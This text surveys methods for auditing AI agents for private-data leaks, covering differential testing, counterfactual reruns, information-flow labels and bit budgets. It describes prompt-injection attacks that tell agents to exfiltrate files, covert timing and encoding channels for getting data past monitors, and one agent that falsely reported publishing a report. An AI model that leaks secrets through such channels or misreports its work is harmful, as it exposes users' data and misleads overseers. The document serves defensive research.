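Reader accuracy far below 50 percent also reveals the secret. When GPT-5.4 tried to avoid all associations with the secret word, its stories moved so far from it that the reader nearly always chose the wrong word. Someone who knew about the instruction could reverse the reader's answers and be right 91 percent of the time. An ordinary similarity score would miss this because it treats only closeness as evidence of a leak.

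How much leaked depended heavily on the type of writing. Short jokes revealed nothing measurable, partly because the models kept repeating the same few. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Five-paragraph essays gave results close to chance for every model except Llama 4. A support agent's replies are probably more like the essays than the stories, since the ticket determines most of what the agent writes. Holtzman and West used single words as secrets and caution that real confidential information may behave differently.

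The results also depend on which model reads the output. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 87 percent of DeepSeek's stories correctly, compared with 78 percent when DeepSeek read them itself. A weak judge can make an output look safer than it is, so an auditor should use the strongest available model. Even a strong judge can only detect a leak this way if the output shares some meaning with the secret. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, found that a secret can also shift a model's output on unrelated subjects, where there is no shared meaning.

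## Changing the source and running the task again

Unlike the methods described so far, a differential test doesn't have to recognise anything about the leaked data, such as its bytes, format, hash or meaning. The auditor runs the same task twice, changing only the secret, and compares the outputs. If a tool's request to an outside service changes whenever Dana Reyes's phone number changes, the request depends on the number, even if the auditor can't decode any of it.

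The hard part is keeping everything else the same. The output of programs and models varies between runs for many harmless reasons, and the auditor has to separate those differences from the ones the secret caused.

### From Privacy Oracle to Agrigento

In *Privacy oracle*, Jung, Sheth and colleagues (2008) used this method to test 26 popular programs, including file utilities, media players and messaging software. They changed the information they gave a program, recorded its network traffic and looked for the parts that had changed. To line up the traffic from different runs, they used algorithms that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. They found many small leaks that nobody had reported before.

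Privacy Oracle restored the operating system to the same saved state before each run, but the network traffic could still vary. It could not handle random tokens or encryption, and it raised false alarms when messages appeared in a different order. Those limits mattered more as phone apps filled their traffic with random identifiers and timestamps. Continella, Fratantonio and colleagues (2017), in *Obfuscation-Resilient Privacy Leak Detection for Mobile Apps Through Differential Analysis*, built Agrigento to make the method work on Android apps. It has two phases:

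1. Agrigento runs the app repeatedly with the same private data and combines the recorded traffic into a baseline. It stops when three runs in a row show nothing new, or after 20 runs.
2. It changes some of the private data, such as the phone's identifier or location, runs the app again and compares the traffic with the baseline.

From a study of 15 apps, Continella and colleagues identified six causes of random variation, and they dealt with each one separately:

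| Cause | Example | What Agrigento does |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Session identifiers | Supplies the same random numbers in every run and records the identifiers that Android generates |
| Time | Timestamps | Records the clock readings in the first run and replays them later |
| State of the phone | Free memory | Reports constant values |
| Encryption | Random padding | Records the plaintext and puts it in place of the ciphertext |
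| Values from a server | Cookies | Ignores values that a server sent earlier in the run |
| Order of events | A screen that loads slowly | Repeats the same taps and combines several runs |

Without these steps, about 82 percent of the apps in one test still produced unexplained differences, however many baseline runs Agrigento had made.

Agrigento flags any difference that it can't match to a harmless cause. A search for canaries misses a leak when the matching fails, but Agrigento uses matching only to rule out harmless differences, so a failed match causes a false alarm instead. For example, if an app does its own encryption without using Android's functions, Agrigento flags the result. The one exception is that Agrigento ignores differences caused by certain Google libraries, which proved too complex to analyse, so it could miss a leak through one of them.

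### What Agrigento found in 1,004 apps

Most of the 1,004 apps came from earlier studies, so Agrigento could be compared with other detectors. In one set of 750 apps, Agrigento flagged 278. ReCon, which looks for the typical structure of requests that contain private data, flagged 155. Three tools that track data through an app's code each flagged between 44 and 72.

Some of that gap arose because the researchers operated the apps differently. When ReCon analysed the traffic that Agrigento recorded, it flagged 229 apps. Agrigento flagged all of those and 49 more. Continella and colleagues inspected the 49 by hand and confirmed leaks in 32. They found no leak in five and could not tell whether the other 12 leaked because the code was too complex.

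They also tested the 100 most popular apps of July 2016. Agrigento flagged 46, and 42 of them did leak private data. In 11 apps, the researchers couldn't find the leaked value in the traffic even after decryption, because the app had disguised it in some other way. The results were much less clear when Agrigento changed only one kind of data at a time:

| Data that Agrigento changed | Correct alarms | False alarms |
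|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 42 | 4 |
| Android ID, which identifies a phone | 38 | 5 |
| IMEI, the phone's serial number | 22 | 9 |
| MAC address | 11 | 11 |
| Phone number | 0 | 16 |

All 16 alarms about phone numbers were false. When an app's traffic contains unexplained noise, Agrigento raises an alarm whichever value it changes. If the app leaks only the Android ID, these alarms count as correct in the first two rows and false in the others.

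The same problem probably makes the combined result look better than it is. In a separate check, 28 of 100 popular apps raised an alarm even though Agrigento had changed nothing. Only four of the 46 flagged apps counted as false alarms, so most of the noisy apps must also have leaked something. Their alarms counted as correct whether the leak or the noise had caused them. An auditor who uses this method should always do an extra run with nothing changed to see whether it raises the same alarm.

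Agrigento's clearest success was with InMobi, a popular advertising library. The library hashed the Android ID, masked the hash with a random number, combined it with other data and encrypted the result. A list of hashes or standard decoders would not have found the ID. Agrigento fixed the random numbers and recorded the encryption, so the masked hash changed between runs only when the Android ID did. It found 20 apps that sent information to InMobi.

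Agrigento took 98 minutes on average to test an app. It also had gaps that apply to any test of this kind. It couldn't get past login screens, so it never ran some parts of the apps, and it could miss an app that encoded information in the number of requests it sent.

### Testing the tool, then the agent

An auditor should test a tool without the model first. An ordinary program is much more predictable than a language model, so the auditor may need only a few runs, and any dependence must come from the tool. For `read_ticket`, the test could go as follows:

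1. Set up a copy of the tool with a fixed clock and fixed random numbers. Record the help-desk system's replies and play them back in every run.
2. Choose two secrets of the same length and type, such as the phone numbers 202-555-0143 and 202-555-0178.
3. Run the tool with the first number until the output stops changing, apart from differences that the auditor can explain.
4. Change the number everywhere it occurs in the source, run the tool again and compare its results, error messages, files and network requests.
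5. Go back to the first number and check that the difference disappears.

The secrets need to match in features such as length and validity, because a tool may otherwise treat them differently for trivial reasons. If one phone number is longer than the other, the output's length will probably change too, and if one is invalid, the tool may return an error. DIFFUZZ likewise lets the auditor restrict the secrets, for example to hashes of a fixed length, so that the comparison stays meaningful. If the length is confidential, the auditor should test it separately with values of different lengths.

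This test detects many hashes that a precomputed list would miss. If a tool joins the phone number to the customer's name before hashing, the result still changes when the number changes, so the auditor doesn't need to guess how the tool made the hash.

Next, the auditor runs the complete agent more than once with each secret, because the model's output will vary even when recorded tool results are played back to keep the outside world the same. *CredLeakBench* (2026), a set of tests for leaked credentials, notes that model services are not exactly deterministic, so the record of a run can differ each time.

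Repeated runs also need protection against side effects, because an agent that sends an email in the first run will send it again in the next nine. *CredLeakBench* uses only made-up secrets and keeps all traffic on the test computer. The auditor should also restore the agent's memory to its starting state before every run, so that a note about the first secret can't influence a run with the second.

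### Five runs with each secret

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the support agent's web searches depend on a customer's subscription. The ticket says either "gold" or "free", which have the same number of letters. The auditor does five runs with each version, in random order, and counts the searches:

| Subscription | Searches in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 7, 6, 8, 7, 9 | 7.4 |
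| Free | 3, 4, 2, 5, 3 | 3.4 |

Neither word appears in any search, but every gold run has more searches than every free run. A *permutation test* calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. If the subscription made no difference, the labels "gold" and "free" would be arbitrary, and any five of the ten runs could equally well have had the gold label. The number of ways to choose five runs out of ten is

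$$\binom{10}{5} = \frac{10!}{5!\,5!} = 252.$$

Only two of these produce a difference of 4.0 or more between the averages: the actual labels and the same labels swapped. The *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if the subscription has no effect, is therefore

$$p = \frac{2}{252} \approx 0.008.$$

That is strong evidence that the searches depend on the subscription. The chance of a leak also depends on how common such leaks are, so it is not necessarily 99.2 percent.

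The groups don't have to separate perfectly. If the lowest gold run had five searches and the highest free run had six, four of the 252 choices would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, and the p-value would be 0.016. But the number of runs limits how strong the evidence can be:

| Runs with each secret | Possible choices | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.100 |
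| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With three runs each, even a perfect separation can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) recommended permutation tests for finding out how websites use personal data. They proved that an information flow exists exactly when changing the secret input has a causal effect on what the observer sees. An auditor can therefore use the same methods as a medical trial, including random assignment. Without it, the auditor might do all the gold runs in the morning and all the free runs in the afternoon, and a change in the model service at noon could look like a leak.

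The method also suits agents because it doesn't require the measurements to follow a bell curve and because it works for remote services that the auditor can't reset.

### Choosing what to measure in advance

The auditor has to choose which feature to compare before looking at the results. For an agent, the feature might be the number of searches, the choice of tool, the length of a request or the time before a reply. If the auditor checks enough features, one will usually differ by chance. Out of 20 features that don't depend on the secret, one on average will have a p-value below 0.05.

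A common correction divides the threshold by the number of features. For 20 features, the threshold falls to 0.0025, which takes at least six runs with each secret to reach. It's usually better to do a few trial runs, choose one or two promising features and then test them on new runs.

The choice can decide whether the test finds anything. In 20 repetitions of an experiment, Tschantz and colleagues sent five browsers to websites about cars and left five others idle, then collected the advertisements that Google showed each browser. They analysed the same data in several ways:

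| Feature | Repetitions with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Number of advertisements containing car-related words | 18 of 20 |
| Overall similarity of the advertisements | 18 of 20 |
| Whether a browser received any advertisement with such a word | 0 of 20 |

The feature in the last row ignores how many car advertisements each browser received, which was where the groups differed.

Another mistake is to count every message as a separate observation. Tschantz and colleagues also used a standard chi-squared test, which in this case treated each advertisement as independent. When they repeated the experiment without sending any browser to the car websites, they still got 12 significant differences from this test, compared with one from each permutation test. Advertisements in the same browser tend to resemble each other, as do the messages in one run of an agent. Ten runs with 50 messages each therefore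 provide ten observations, not 500.

### Changes that prove nothing and flows that stay hidden

Good encryption is randomised, so comparing one run with each secret would always show a change, and comparing many runs would show no useful pattern. The auditor can avoid this by fixing the random numbers on a test machine or recording the data before encryption. Fixing them on a live system would be dangerous, because predictable random numbers can make encryption breakable. If someone else's server does the encryption, the auditor can still compare the length, number, timing and destination of the messages.

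**Noise from the model.** A few runs can reveal a strong dependence but easily miss a weak one. Suppose the agent takes some unusual action in one run out of five on average with the first secret and never with the second. In five runs with each secret, the action has a 33 percent chance of never happening. If it happens once, the p-value is still 1. It has to happen in four of the five runs with the first secret to bring the p-value down to 0.048.

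A copied canary is much stronger evidence. Tschantz and colleagues treat searching for a random marker as a special case of the permutation test, in which the p-value is the chance of the marker appearing by coincidence. That chance is practically zero for a long random string, so a single run is enough. The auditor should therefore keep searching for canaries during a differential test.

This test can miss a leak that only rare values trigger. If a tool reports only phone numbers that end in 00, two random numbers have about a 2 percent chance of exposing the flow. The auditor would need to try 299 random numbers for a 95 percent chance of triggering the report.

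DIFFUZZ, a tool by Nilizadeh and colleagues, automatically searches for pairs of inputs that reveal a leak. It makes small changes to the inputs, keeps the new inputs that increase the measured difference between the two runs or reach new parts of the code, and then changes those further. It found problems in some programs that two other analysis tools had classified as safe. It can still miss a flow, and trying thousands of pairs is much more practical for a fast program than for an agent.

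Some flows are both rare and hard to observe. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that may send only the exact reply its user has approved. An outsider's email tells the agent to send a piece of private data instead. If the data differs from the approved reply, a monitor blocks the attempt, and the agent sends the reply at the planned time. If the data matches the reply, the monitor allows the attempt, and the same text goes out one step early. The outsider receives the same message in both cases but can tell from its timing whether the data matched the reply. An auditor would find this flow only by testing a secret identical to the reply and measuring when the message is sent.

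If changing the secret changes the output, the output depends on the secret, but this doesn't show how much a receiver could learn. If the secret is a phone number, for example, the output might contain the whole number, its last digit or only whether the number is valid. The auditor can narrow this down by changing one part of the secret at a time. If changing the last digit affects the output but changing any other digit doesn't, the tool probably uses only the last digit.

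The size of the change is a poor measure of a leak. Agrigento gives each app a risk score based on how many bits of its traffic changed, but a hash can change completely when the secret changes by one digit. Random noise can also produce a high score. Agrigento flagged four popular apps in which the researchers found no leak, and two of them scored more than 8,500 bits.

### Asking what would have happened

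The subscription example shows how a secret can affect what an agent does without appearing in any text. Cai and colleagues give an example in which the source is hostile text. An agent normally searches the web and then runs some code. A planted search result tells it to send its findings to an outside address first, and the agent does so with a different tool. The findings contain none of the planted instructions. However, the agent copied the outside address from the search result, although Cai and colleagues say that such attacks leave no trace of the source's text. An auditor should therefore search the complete tool call before concluding that only the agent's behaviour changed.

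When its text comparisons find nothing, NeuroTaint uses a model to check for this kind of influence. It replaces the suspected source in the record with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and has the model predict whether the agent would still have made the same tool call. If the model predicts that it would not, NeuroTaint reports a flow. TaintBench has 40 flows that require this kind of evidence, and NeuroTaint found 37 of them.

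The questions average 457 tokens each and work on old records that nobody can run again. But the answer is only a prediction about a run that never happened, and Cai and colleagues caution that the model's confidence score is not a calibrated probability. In a leak audit, removing the whole source would also cause many false alarms, because the support agent would obviously act differently without ticket 4471. The auditor should instead ask what would have happened with a different phone number or subscription, and then run the agent again to check the important cases.

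NeuroTaint normally replaces one source at a time, so it can miss a flow if two sources contain the same secret. If the ticket and a saved note both say "gold", the agent may act the same way when only one is replaced, so the auditor has to replace both together.

### Running the agent again

Several recent defences run the agent again, mainly to detect instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's results. *MELON* (2025) keeps the tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally requires no tools. If the agent still makes a tool call similar to one in the original run, the instruction for that call probably came from the tool results.

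*AgentSentry* (2026) compares up to four versions, each pairing the original or a neutral request with the original or a cleaned tool result. It repeats each version and measures how often the agent chooses the same action. The repeated runs have no side effects, so the agent doesn't actually send anything.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call before it takes effect. It rewrites the tool results to weaken any instructions while keeping the facts, runs the agent again and blocks the call if the agent no longer makes it. The researchers decided against asking the agent to explain itself because a manipulated model can produce a false, harmless-sounding explanation for a harmful action.

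AttriGuard blocked every attack in a standard set and roughly doubled the tokens the agent used. When attackers knew how the defence worked and could adapt to it, 6.6 percent of their attacks succeeded against an agent based on Gemini 2.5. The other defences that had done well on the standard attacks let through between 29.5 and 82 percent of these adapted attacks.

He and colleagues weaken instructions instead of changing secrets, so their results don't show how well the method would find leaks. But two of their techniques would help in a leak audit. AttriGuard accepts tool calls that mean the same thing even if the wording differs, which reduces false alarms from random variation. It also reruns one step at a time, keeping the earlier steps unchanged, so that small harmless differences don't add up until the two runs have little in common.

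Keeping the earlier steps can also hide a leak. Suppose the word "gold" made the agent choose a different search at step 2, and the auditor changes the word but repeats only step 5. The record still contains the search from step 2, so the agent may continue as before. An auditor should use complete runs to find out whether there is a dependence and single steps to locate it.

### Dependence that the task requires

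Some of the dependences the test finds will be part of the task, not leaks. Dongol describes an assistant that Alice allows to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an outsider's email says "send your calendar", the reply will change with the calendar, but an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same thing. If the email also asks for a private reset code and the assistant includes it, the outsider learns something that no meeting request would have revealed.

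Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference version that does the same task but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The planted instruction causes a leak only if it lets the outsider tell apart two secrets that no email would let them tell apart with the reference version.

An auditor can approximate this comparison by running the task several times with each combination of two reset codes and two emails, one containing the planted instruction and the other an ordinary meeting request. If the replies change with the code only when the email contains the instruction, the instruction probably caused a leak. The auditor should try several kinds of ordinary request before deciding, since the agent may reveal the same information as part of carrying out one of them.

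## Limiting what can leave, whatever its form

A differential test can show that an output depends on a secret, but it can miss a leak that happens rarely. A defender who controls the application around the model can instead restrict what the agent sends, without trying to recognise the content. The application can track where data came from, limit the agent to a short list of messages, or send only content that someone has approved.

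### Labels that stay with the data

A label records how secret a piece of data is or who may read it. The application attaches a label when a tool reads a source, and gives anything made from several inputs the strictest of their labels. If the agent summarises ticket 4471, the summary gets the ticket's label even if the two texts share no words. If a tool encrypts Dana Reyes's phone number, the ciphertext gets the phone number's label. The application doesn't have to decode or understand the summary or the ciphertext.

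Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES on this rule, which goes back to Denning's 1976 model. In its simplest form, data is either public or secret, and combining the two gives secret data. A more useful form labels each item with the set of people who may read it. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the permitted readers of two documents, a text derived from both may go only to people on both lists:

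$$R_{xy} = R_x \cap R_y.$$

Suppose only Priya and Tom are allowed to read ticket 4471, and only Tom and Lena are allowed to read an engineer's note about error 403. An answer that draws on both may go only to Tom.

FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, because an outsider can plant instructions in a ticket. Before each tool call, ordinary code outside the model compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

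- A tool that does something consequential may run only if the decision to call it, and its arguments, depended on trusted data alone.
- A tool that sends data may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

FIDES can't determine which parts of the context a model used to write a particular sentence, so it treats the sentence as based on all of them.

### How FIDES hides data from the planner

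If the model reads ticket 4471 directly, everything it writes afterwards gets the ticket's label, including a harmless web search for "error 403". FIDES therefore hides restricted data from the *planner*, the model that chooses the tool calls. Suppose Priya asks the agent to send Tom a summary of the ticket:

1. The planner calls `read_ticket`. The ticket has a stricter label than the conversation so far, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, `#read_ticket_0`.
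2. The planner requests a summary of `#read_ticket_0`. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the ticket and writes the summary. FIDES stores this as `#query_llm_0`, with the ticket's label.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with Tom as the recipient and `#query_llm_0` as the text. FIDES inserts the summary, checks that Tom may read it, and sends the message.

The planner hasn't seen the ticket, so it can still search the web for something else. If it puts `#query_llm_0` into a search, that search gets the ticket's label and the second policy blocks it.

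For some tasks, the planner needs information from the ticket. It can open the variable, but the whole conversation then takes on the ticket's label. It can also query the second model and restrict the answer, for example to yes or no. FIDES records the type of answer in the label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, the planner writes its whole plan before any outside data arrives. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, based on the user's request. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. To extract something from a text, it uses a second model that has no tools, as FIDES does. The interpreter also tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these tags before each tool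 call. In an example from the news site TechSpot, the planner writes `email = get_last_email()` and never receives the email itself.

The planner can't change its plan after a tool returns something unexpected. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with FIDES, whose planner may open a variable and accept the stricter label.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents and keeps a value's tags when one agent passes it to another. Its tests used only a trivial policy, so they don't show how well the tags prevent leaks between agents.

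### Approving a release

Labels never become less strict by themselves, so a useful agent needs *declassification*, a way to release restricted data. CaMeL can ask the user to confirm a flow that breaks its policy, according to *PolicySniff* (2026).

FIDES can treat the user's request as permission to send data. In the version that Kolluri and colleagues tested, a tool may send data if every recipient is allowed to read it, or if only trusted data led to the call. This stops a planted instruction from sending the ticket to an outsider, but it doesn't stop the planner from mistakenly passing the hidden ticket to a web search when no untrusted text influenced the call. An auditor looking for accidental leaks should check whether the policy always requires every recipient to be allowed to read the data.

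Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users declassify an item once for all later uses. They decided against it because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so their users approve individual calls. Approvals in *Agent libOS* (2026) are narrower. Each one works once, for one exact text and one recipient, so an agent can't get approval for one message and then send another.

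A model can also decide whether content may leave. In FlowSeal, a defence by Shim and colleagues, a model checks content before a private record goes to an unknown recipient. It returns only `SAFE` or `BLOCKED`, because an explanation could reveal something about the record. Shim and colleagues write that FIDES also leaves enforcement to the model, but in Costa and colleagues' design for FIDES, ordinary code makes the final check.

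### What label checks miss

FIDES tracks explicit flows but not implicit flows, as Denning called them. If the support agent files a public bug report only when a ticket contains an access key, anyone who sees the report can infer that there was a key, even if the text is harmless. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it completely would require forbidding nearly every public action after the agent has read anything secret. Their guarantee also does not cover leaks through timing or the length of network messages.

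*SPA* (2026) covers more of these cases. When a branch or loop in the plan depends on secret data, every step inside it gets the secret label, including the bug report. CaMeL has a similar optional strict mode. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's error handling and other flexible features still make strong guarantees difficult, and recommends a language built for security. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a non-interference theorem for a small formal language that can express agents like CaMeL, but the theorem doesn't automatically apply to CaMeL's Python code.

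Labels also depend on the application's information about its sources and tools. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. FIDES and CaMeL assume that the tools are trustworthy. If `read_ticket` secretly sends the ticket to another server, the application can't check the label first.

Adam and colleagues propose a way to check that assumption. An automated analysis of a tool's code lists everything the tool might read, write or send, and small sandboxes around those operations enforce the limits for each call. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the application also needs proof that the server is running the analyzed code.

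### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without label checks, and never once the checks were on. The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table shows how many tasks agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

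| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Label checks lowered the ordinary agent's task completion rate by about 42 percentage points, and hiding data recovered only eight of them. Some of the remaining loss was intentional. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to follow instructions in a file that FIDES treats as untrusted. Switching to a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, also raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

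Singh and Srinivasa cite a smaller drop in task completion for CaMeL, which completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. The two systems were tested in separate experiments, so the figures don't show that CaMeL reduces task completion less than the other system does.

Both sets of figures are only a rough guide for an audit of private data, because AgentDojo mainly tests resistance to planted instructions. In the FIDES experiment, the system hid data only when it was untrusted, although the design also allows hiding data because it is secret. Hiding secrets as well could lower the completion rate further.

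Completion rates also don't measure the work of supervising agents. Many commercial agents ask for approval before they change or send anything. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without any approvals. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3 percent, FIDES completed 50.1 percent, and Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and policies, completed 59.1 percent. Fewer requests may also improve decisions, because people who see too many start approving them without much thought.

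### When everything becomes secret

The usual objection to labels is that everything soon becomes secret, which researchers call *label creep*. Every document the agent reads can make the label on its context stricter, and nothing makes it looser. The list of permitted readers can even end up empty. If only Priya may read one note and only Lena may read another, nobody may receive an answer based on both. This caution also led to many of the alarms that TaintBench counted against FIDES.

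In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated systems with different numbers, kinds and arrangements of agents. Some designs lost less useful work than others, but none could fully prevent the loss, so they concluded that agents need declassification as well as careful design.

One such design choice is to have the application label each field of a ticket separately, so that the error code stays public while the phone number is restricted. The benefit disappears once a model reads both fields, because its answer then gets the stricter label.

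Another approach is to drop labels that an answer doesn't need. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which inputs influenced an answer. The model then writes a new answer from those inputs alone. It can't copy from inputs it doesn't receive, so the new answer needs only the labels of the selected inputs. The selection could still depend slightly on the inputs left out.

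Some newer systems estimate which inputs matter instead of generating the answer again. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50 percent of the unnecessary labels in a test with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, but in 3.9 percent of runs it missed a real flow and lost a label that it should have kept. *GIF* (2026) highlights the passages that most influenced a tool call and has a language model allow or deny the call. Both systems can let more legitimate work through, but they no longer provide a guarantee, so an audit report on such a system should include its error rate.

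*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. This amount is hard to measure for free text but simple to calculate for an agent that can send only a few fixed messages.

### Counting the bits in a fixed list

If an agent can send only one of $D$ fixed messages, the receiver learns only which one was sent. A refusal counts as one more possible outcome, because the receiver may notice that no message arrived. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, uses this count to limit the information in each use of a channel to $\log_2(D+1)$ bits.

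To see why, write $X$ for the secret and $Y$ for what the receiver observes. The information that $Y$ carries about $X$ is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) \leq H(Y) \leq \log_2(D+1).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once the secret is known. The first inequality holds because $H(Y \mid X)$ can't be negative, and the second because entropy is highest when all $D+1$ outcomes are equally likely. The bound holds even if the agent encrypted, hashed or reworded the secret first, because the receiver still sees one of the same $D+1$ outcomes.

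Suppose the support agent can set a public status page to one of eight values, such as "investigating" or "fixed". Each update then carries at most

$$\log_2(8+1) \approx 3.17 \text{ bits}.$$

Dividing 128 by 3.17 gives 40.4, so leaking a complete 128-bit key would take at least 41 updates. The next table gives the minimum for other secrets and lists:

| Permitted messages | Bits per message, counting refusal | Ten-digit phone number | Access key in ticket 4471 | 128-bit key |
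|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | 21 messages | 46 messages | 81 messages |
| 8 | 3.17 | 11 messages | 23 messages | 41 messages |
| 255 | 8.00 | 5 messages | 9 messages | 16 messages |

These are the numbers of messages needed to identify the whole value with certainty, but someone who can test guesses benefits from far fewer. A single message from the list of eight could cut ten billion possible phone numbers to about 1.1 billion. The limit also doesn't protect very small secrets. Whether a ticket contains an access key is one bit, which a single message can reveal.

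### What the limit leaves out

Metere's $D$ counts kinds of action, such as reading a file or contacting the network, but not what the agent puts in the arguments. An agent with eight permitted actions could still paste a whole ticket into one that sends free text. The limit applies to the data itself only if every argument also has to come from a fixed list. Metere's guarantee also excludes the agent's plain messages to the user.

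Timing can add more information than the message itself. Suppose the agent can update the status page in any second of a given minute, or not at all, and an observer can tell the seconds apart. There are then $8 \times 60 + 1 = 481$ possible outcomes, and each minute can carry

$$\log_2 481 \approx 8.91 \text{ bits}.$$

The minimum number of updates needed to leak a 128-bit key falls from 41 to 15. If one observer can see several destinations, the choice between them adds information in the same way.

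The application can stop the timing of updates from leaking information by publishing the status every hour, whether or not it has changed. Each update then carries at most three bits, since there are eight possible outcomes, so a 128-bit key takes at least 43 hours to leak. If the company also replaces the key every day, at most 72 of its 128 bits can leak through the page before the key expires.

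### A bit budget for each destination

Many agents have to send text that nobody can list in advance. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that instead gives each destination a budget for hidden data, which refills at a fixed rate. Before a message leaves, a scanner estimates how many bits of hidden data the message could carry and subtracts them from the budget. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages to that destination.

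The estimates are deliberately high. The scanner counts up to six bits for each Base64 character, so Dana Reyes's phone number would count as 96 bits in Base64, although about 33 bits are enough to identify one of ten billion numbers. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but harmless attachments and random identifiers also use up the budget. The scanner and the budget therefore only record what they would have blocked at first, so the operator can see what normal traffic looks like before turning on enforcement. Other parts of the monitor, such as the one that blocks recognisable passwords and keys, are active from the start.

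Metere tested the complete monitor, which also rewrites messages to remove hidden data. With every defence on, no measurable capacity remained in any of the text channels tested. The default settings reduced capacity by 60.2 percent on average. Metere wrote both the monitor and the programs that tried to get data past it, so these results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar method.

The budget alone is only as reliable as the estimates of how much each message reveals. A scanner that looks for random-looking text might count almost nothing against the budget for "the digits one to nine in order, then a zero", even though the phrase reveals the whole phone number. Metere also acknowledges that an agent can always reveal one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Releasing messages at fixed intervals hides their original timing, but makes users wait.

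### Approving the content itself

A fixed list is easier to enforce when the application checks the complete message. Singh and Srinivasa tried this on the status report from their encoding experiment, in which a planted instruction told a coding agent to attach the whole `.env` file in Base64. In the harmless version of the task, the agent attached a public template, also in Base64. The agent's sandbox again blocked network access, and a program outside the sandbox could send approved requests.

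The researchers gave that program a rule they call a *publication contract*. It allowed one destination and four exact texts. The first was `status=ok`, and the second added a new line with the encoded public template. The other two were the same texts with a line break at the end. The rule didn't search for secrets at all. They tested it in 12 runs along with two other set-ups, and later tested a more flexible version in four more:

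| Delivery method | Attacks that leaked the file | Harmless reports delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox only | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Requests sent from outside, contents unchecked | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| The same, with the exact rule | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| The same, with the normalised rule | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The exact rule blocked both harmless reports because the agent had typed a backslash and the letter *n* where the rule required a line break. The project's instructions showed the line break in that notation, so the mistake was easy to make. The agent also claimed to have published the report after all four refusals, although nothing had arrived. An auditor should check what the destination received rather than rely on the agent's account.

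The normalised rule accepted several ways of writing a line break and allowed breaks within the Base64 text. It then decoded the attachment and compared it with the public template. Both attacks failed at that comparison, and both harmless reports arrived. In an earlier attempt with this rule, one harmless run reached its step limit before the agent tried to publish anything.

Four runs are too few to estimate how often such a rule would block legitimate work, and Singh and Srinivasa designed the second version after seeing why the first failed. But the protection against leaks doesn't depend on the number of runs, since anyone can read the rule and verify that only fixed, public content passes.

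Counting refusal, the exact rule allows five outcomes, or at most 2.32 bits per request. Any rule that tolerates different formatting, such as the normalised rule, can let out more information if the program forwards the agent's own version. For example, an optional line break that the agent can write in three ways has four possible outcomes and could carry two more bits. The program can avoid this by sending a standard version of the approved text.

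### Choosing a method, and the problem of free text

The right choice depends mostly on what the agent has to send:

| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Tracked data goes only to permitted recipients, provided the labels are right and the tools are honest | Blocked tasks and requests for approval | Moving private data between known people and services |
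| Fixed list of messages | No message carries more than a known number of bits, apart from timing and other routes | The agent can't say anything that isn't on the list | Status updates, sorting tickets, yes-or-no decisions |
| Approved content | Only approved text reaches the destination | Someone has to write the rules or read each message, and harmless variations may fail | Standard notices, forms and rare, sensitive releases |

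Free-text summaries are the hardest case for all three. With labels, a summary of ticket 4471 keeps the ticket's restrictions even if it contains nothing sensitive. Before it can be released to anyone else, a person or a model has to judge its meaning, and either can make mistakes.

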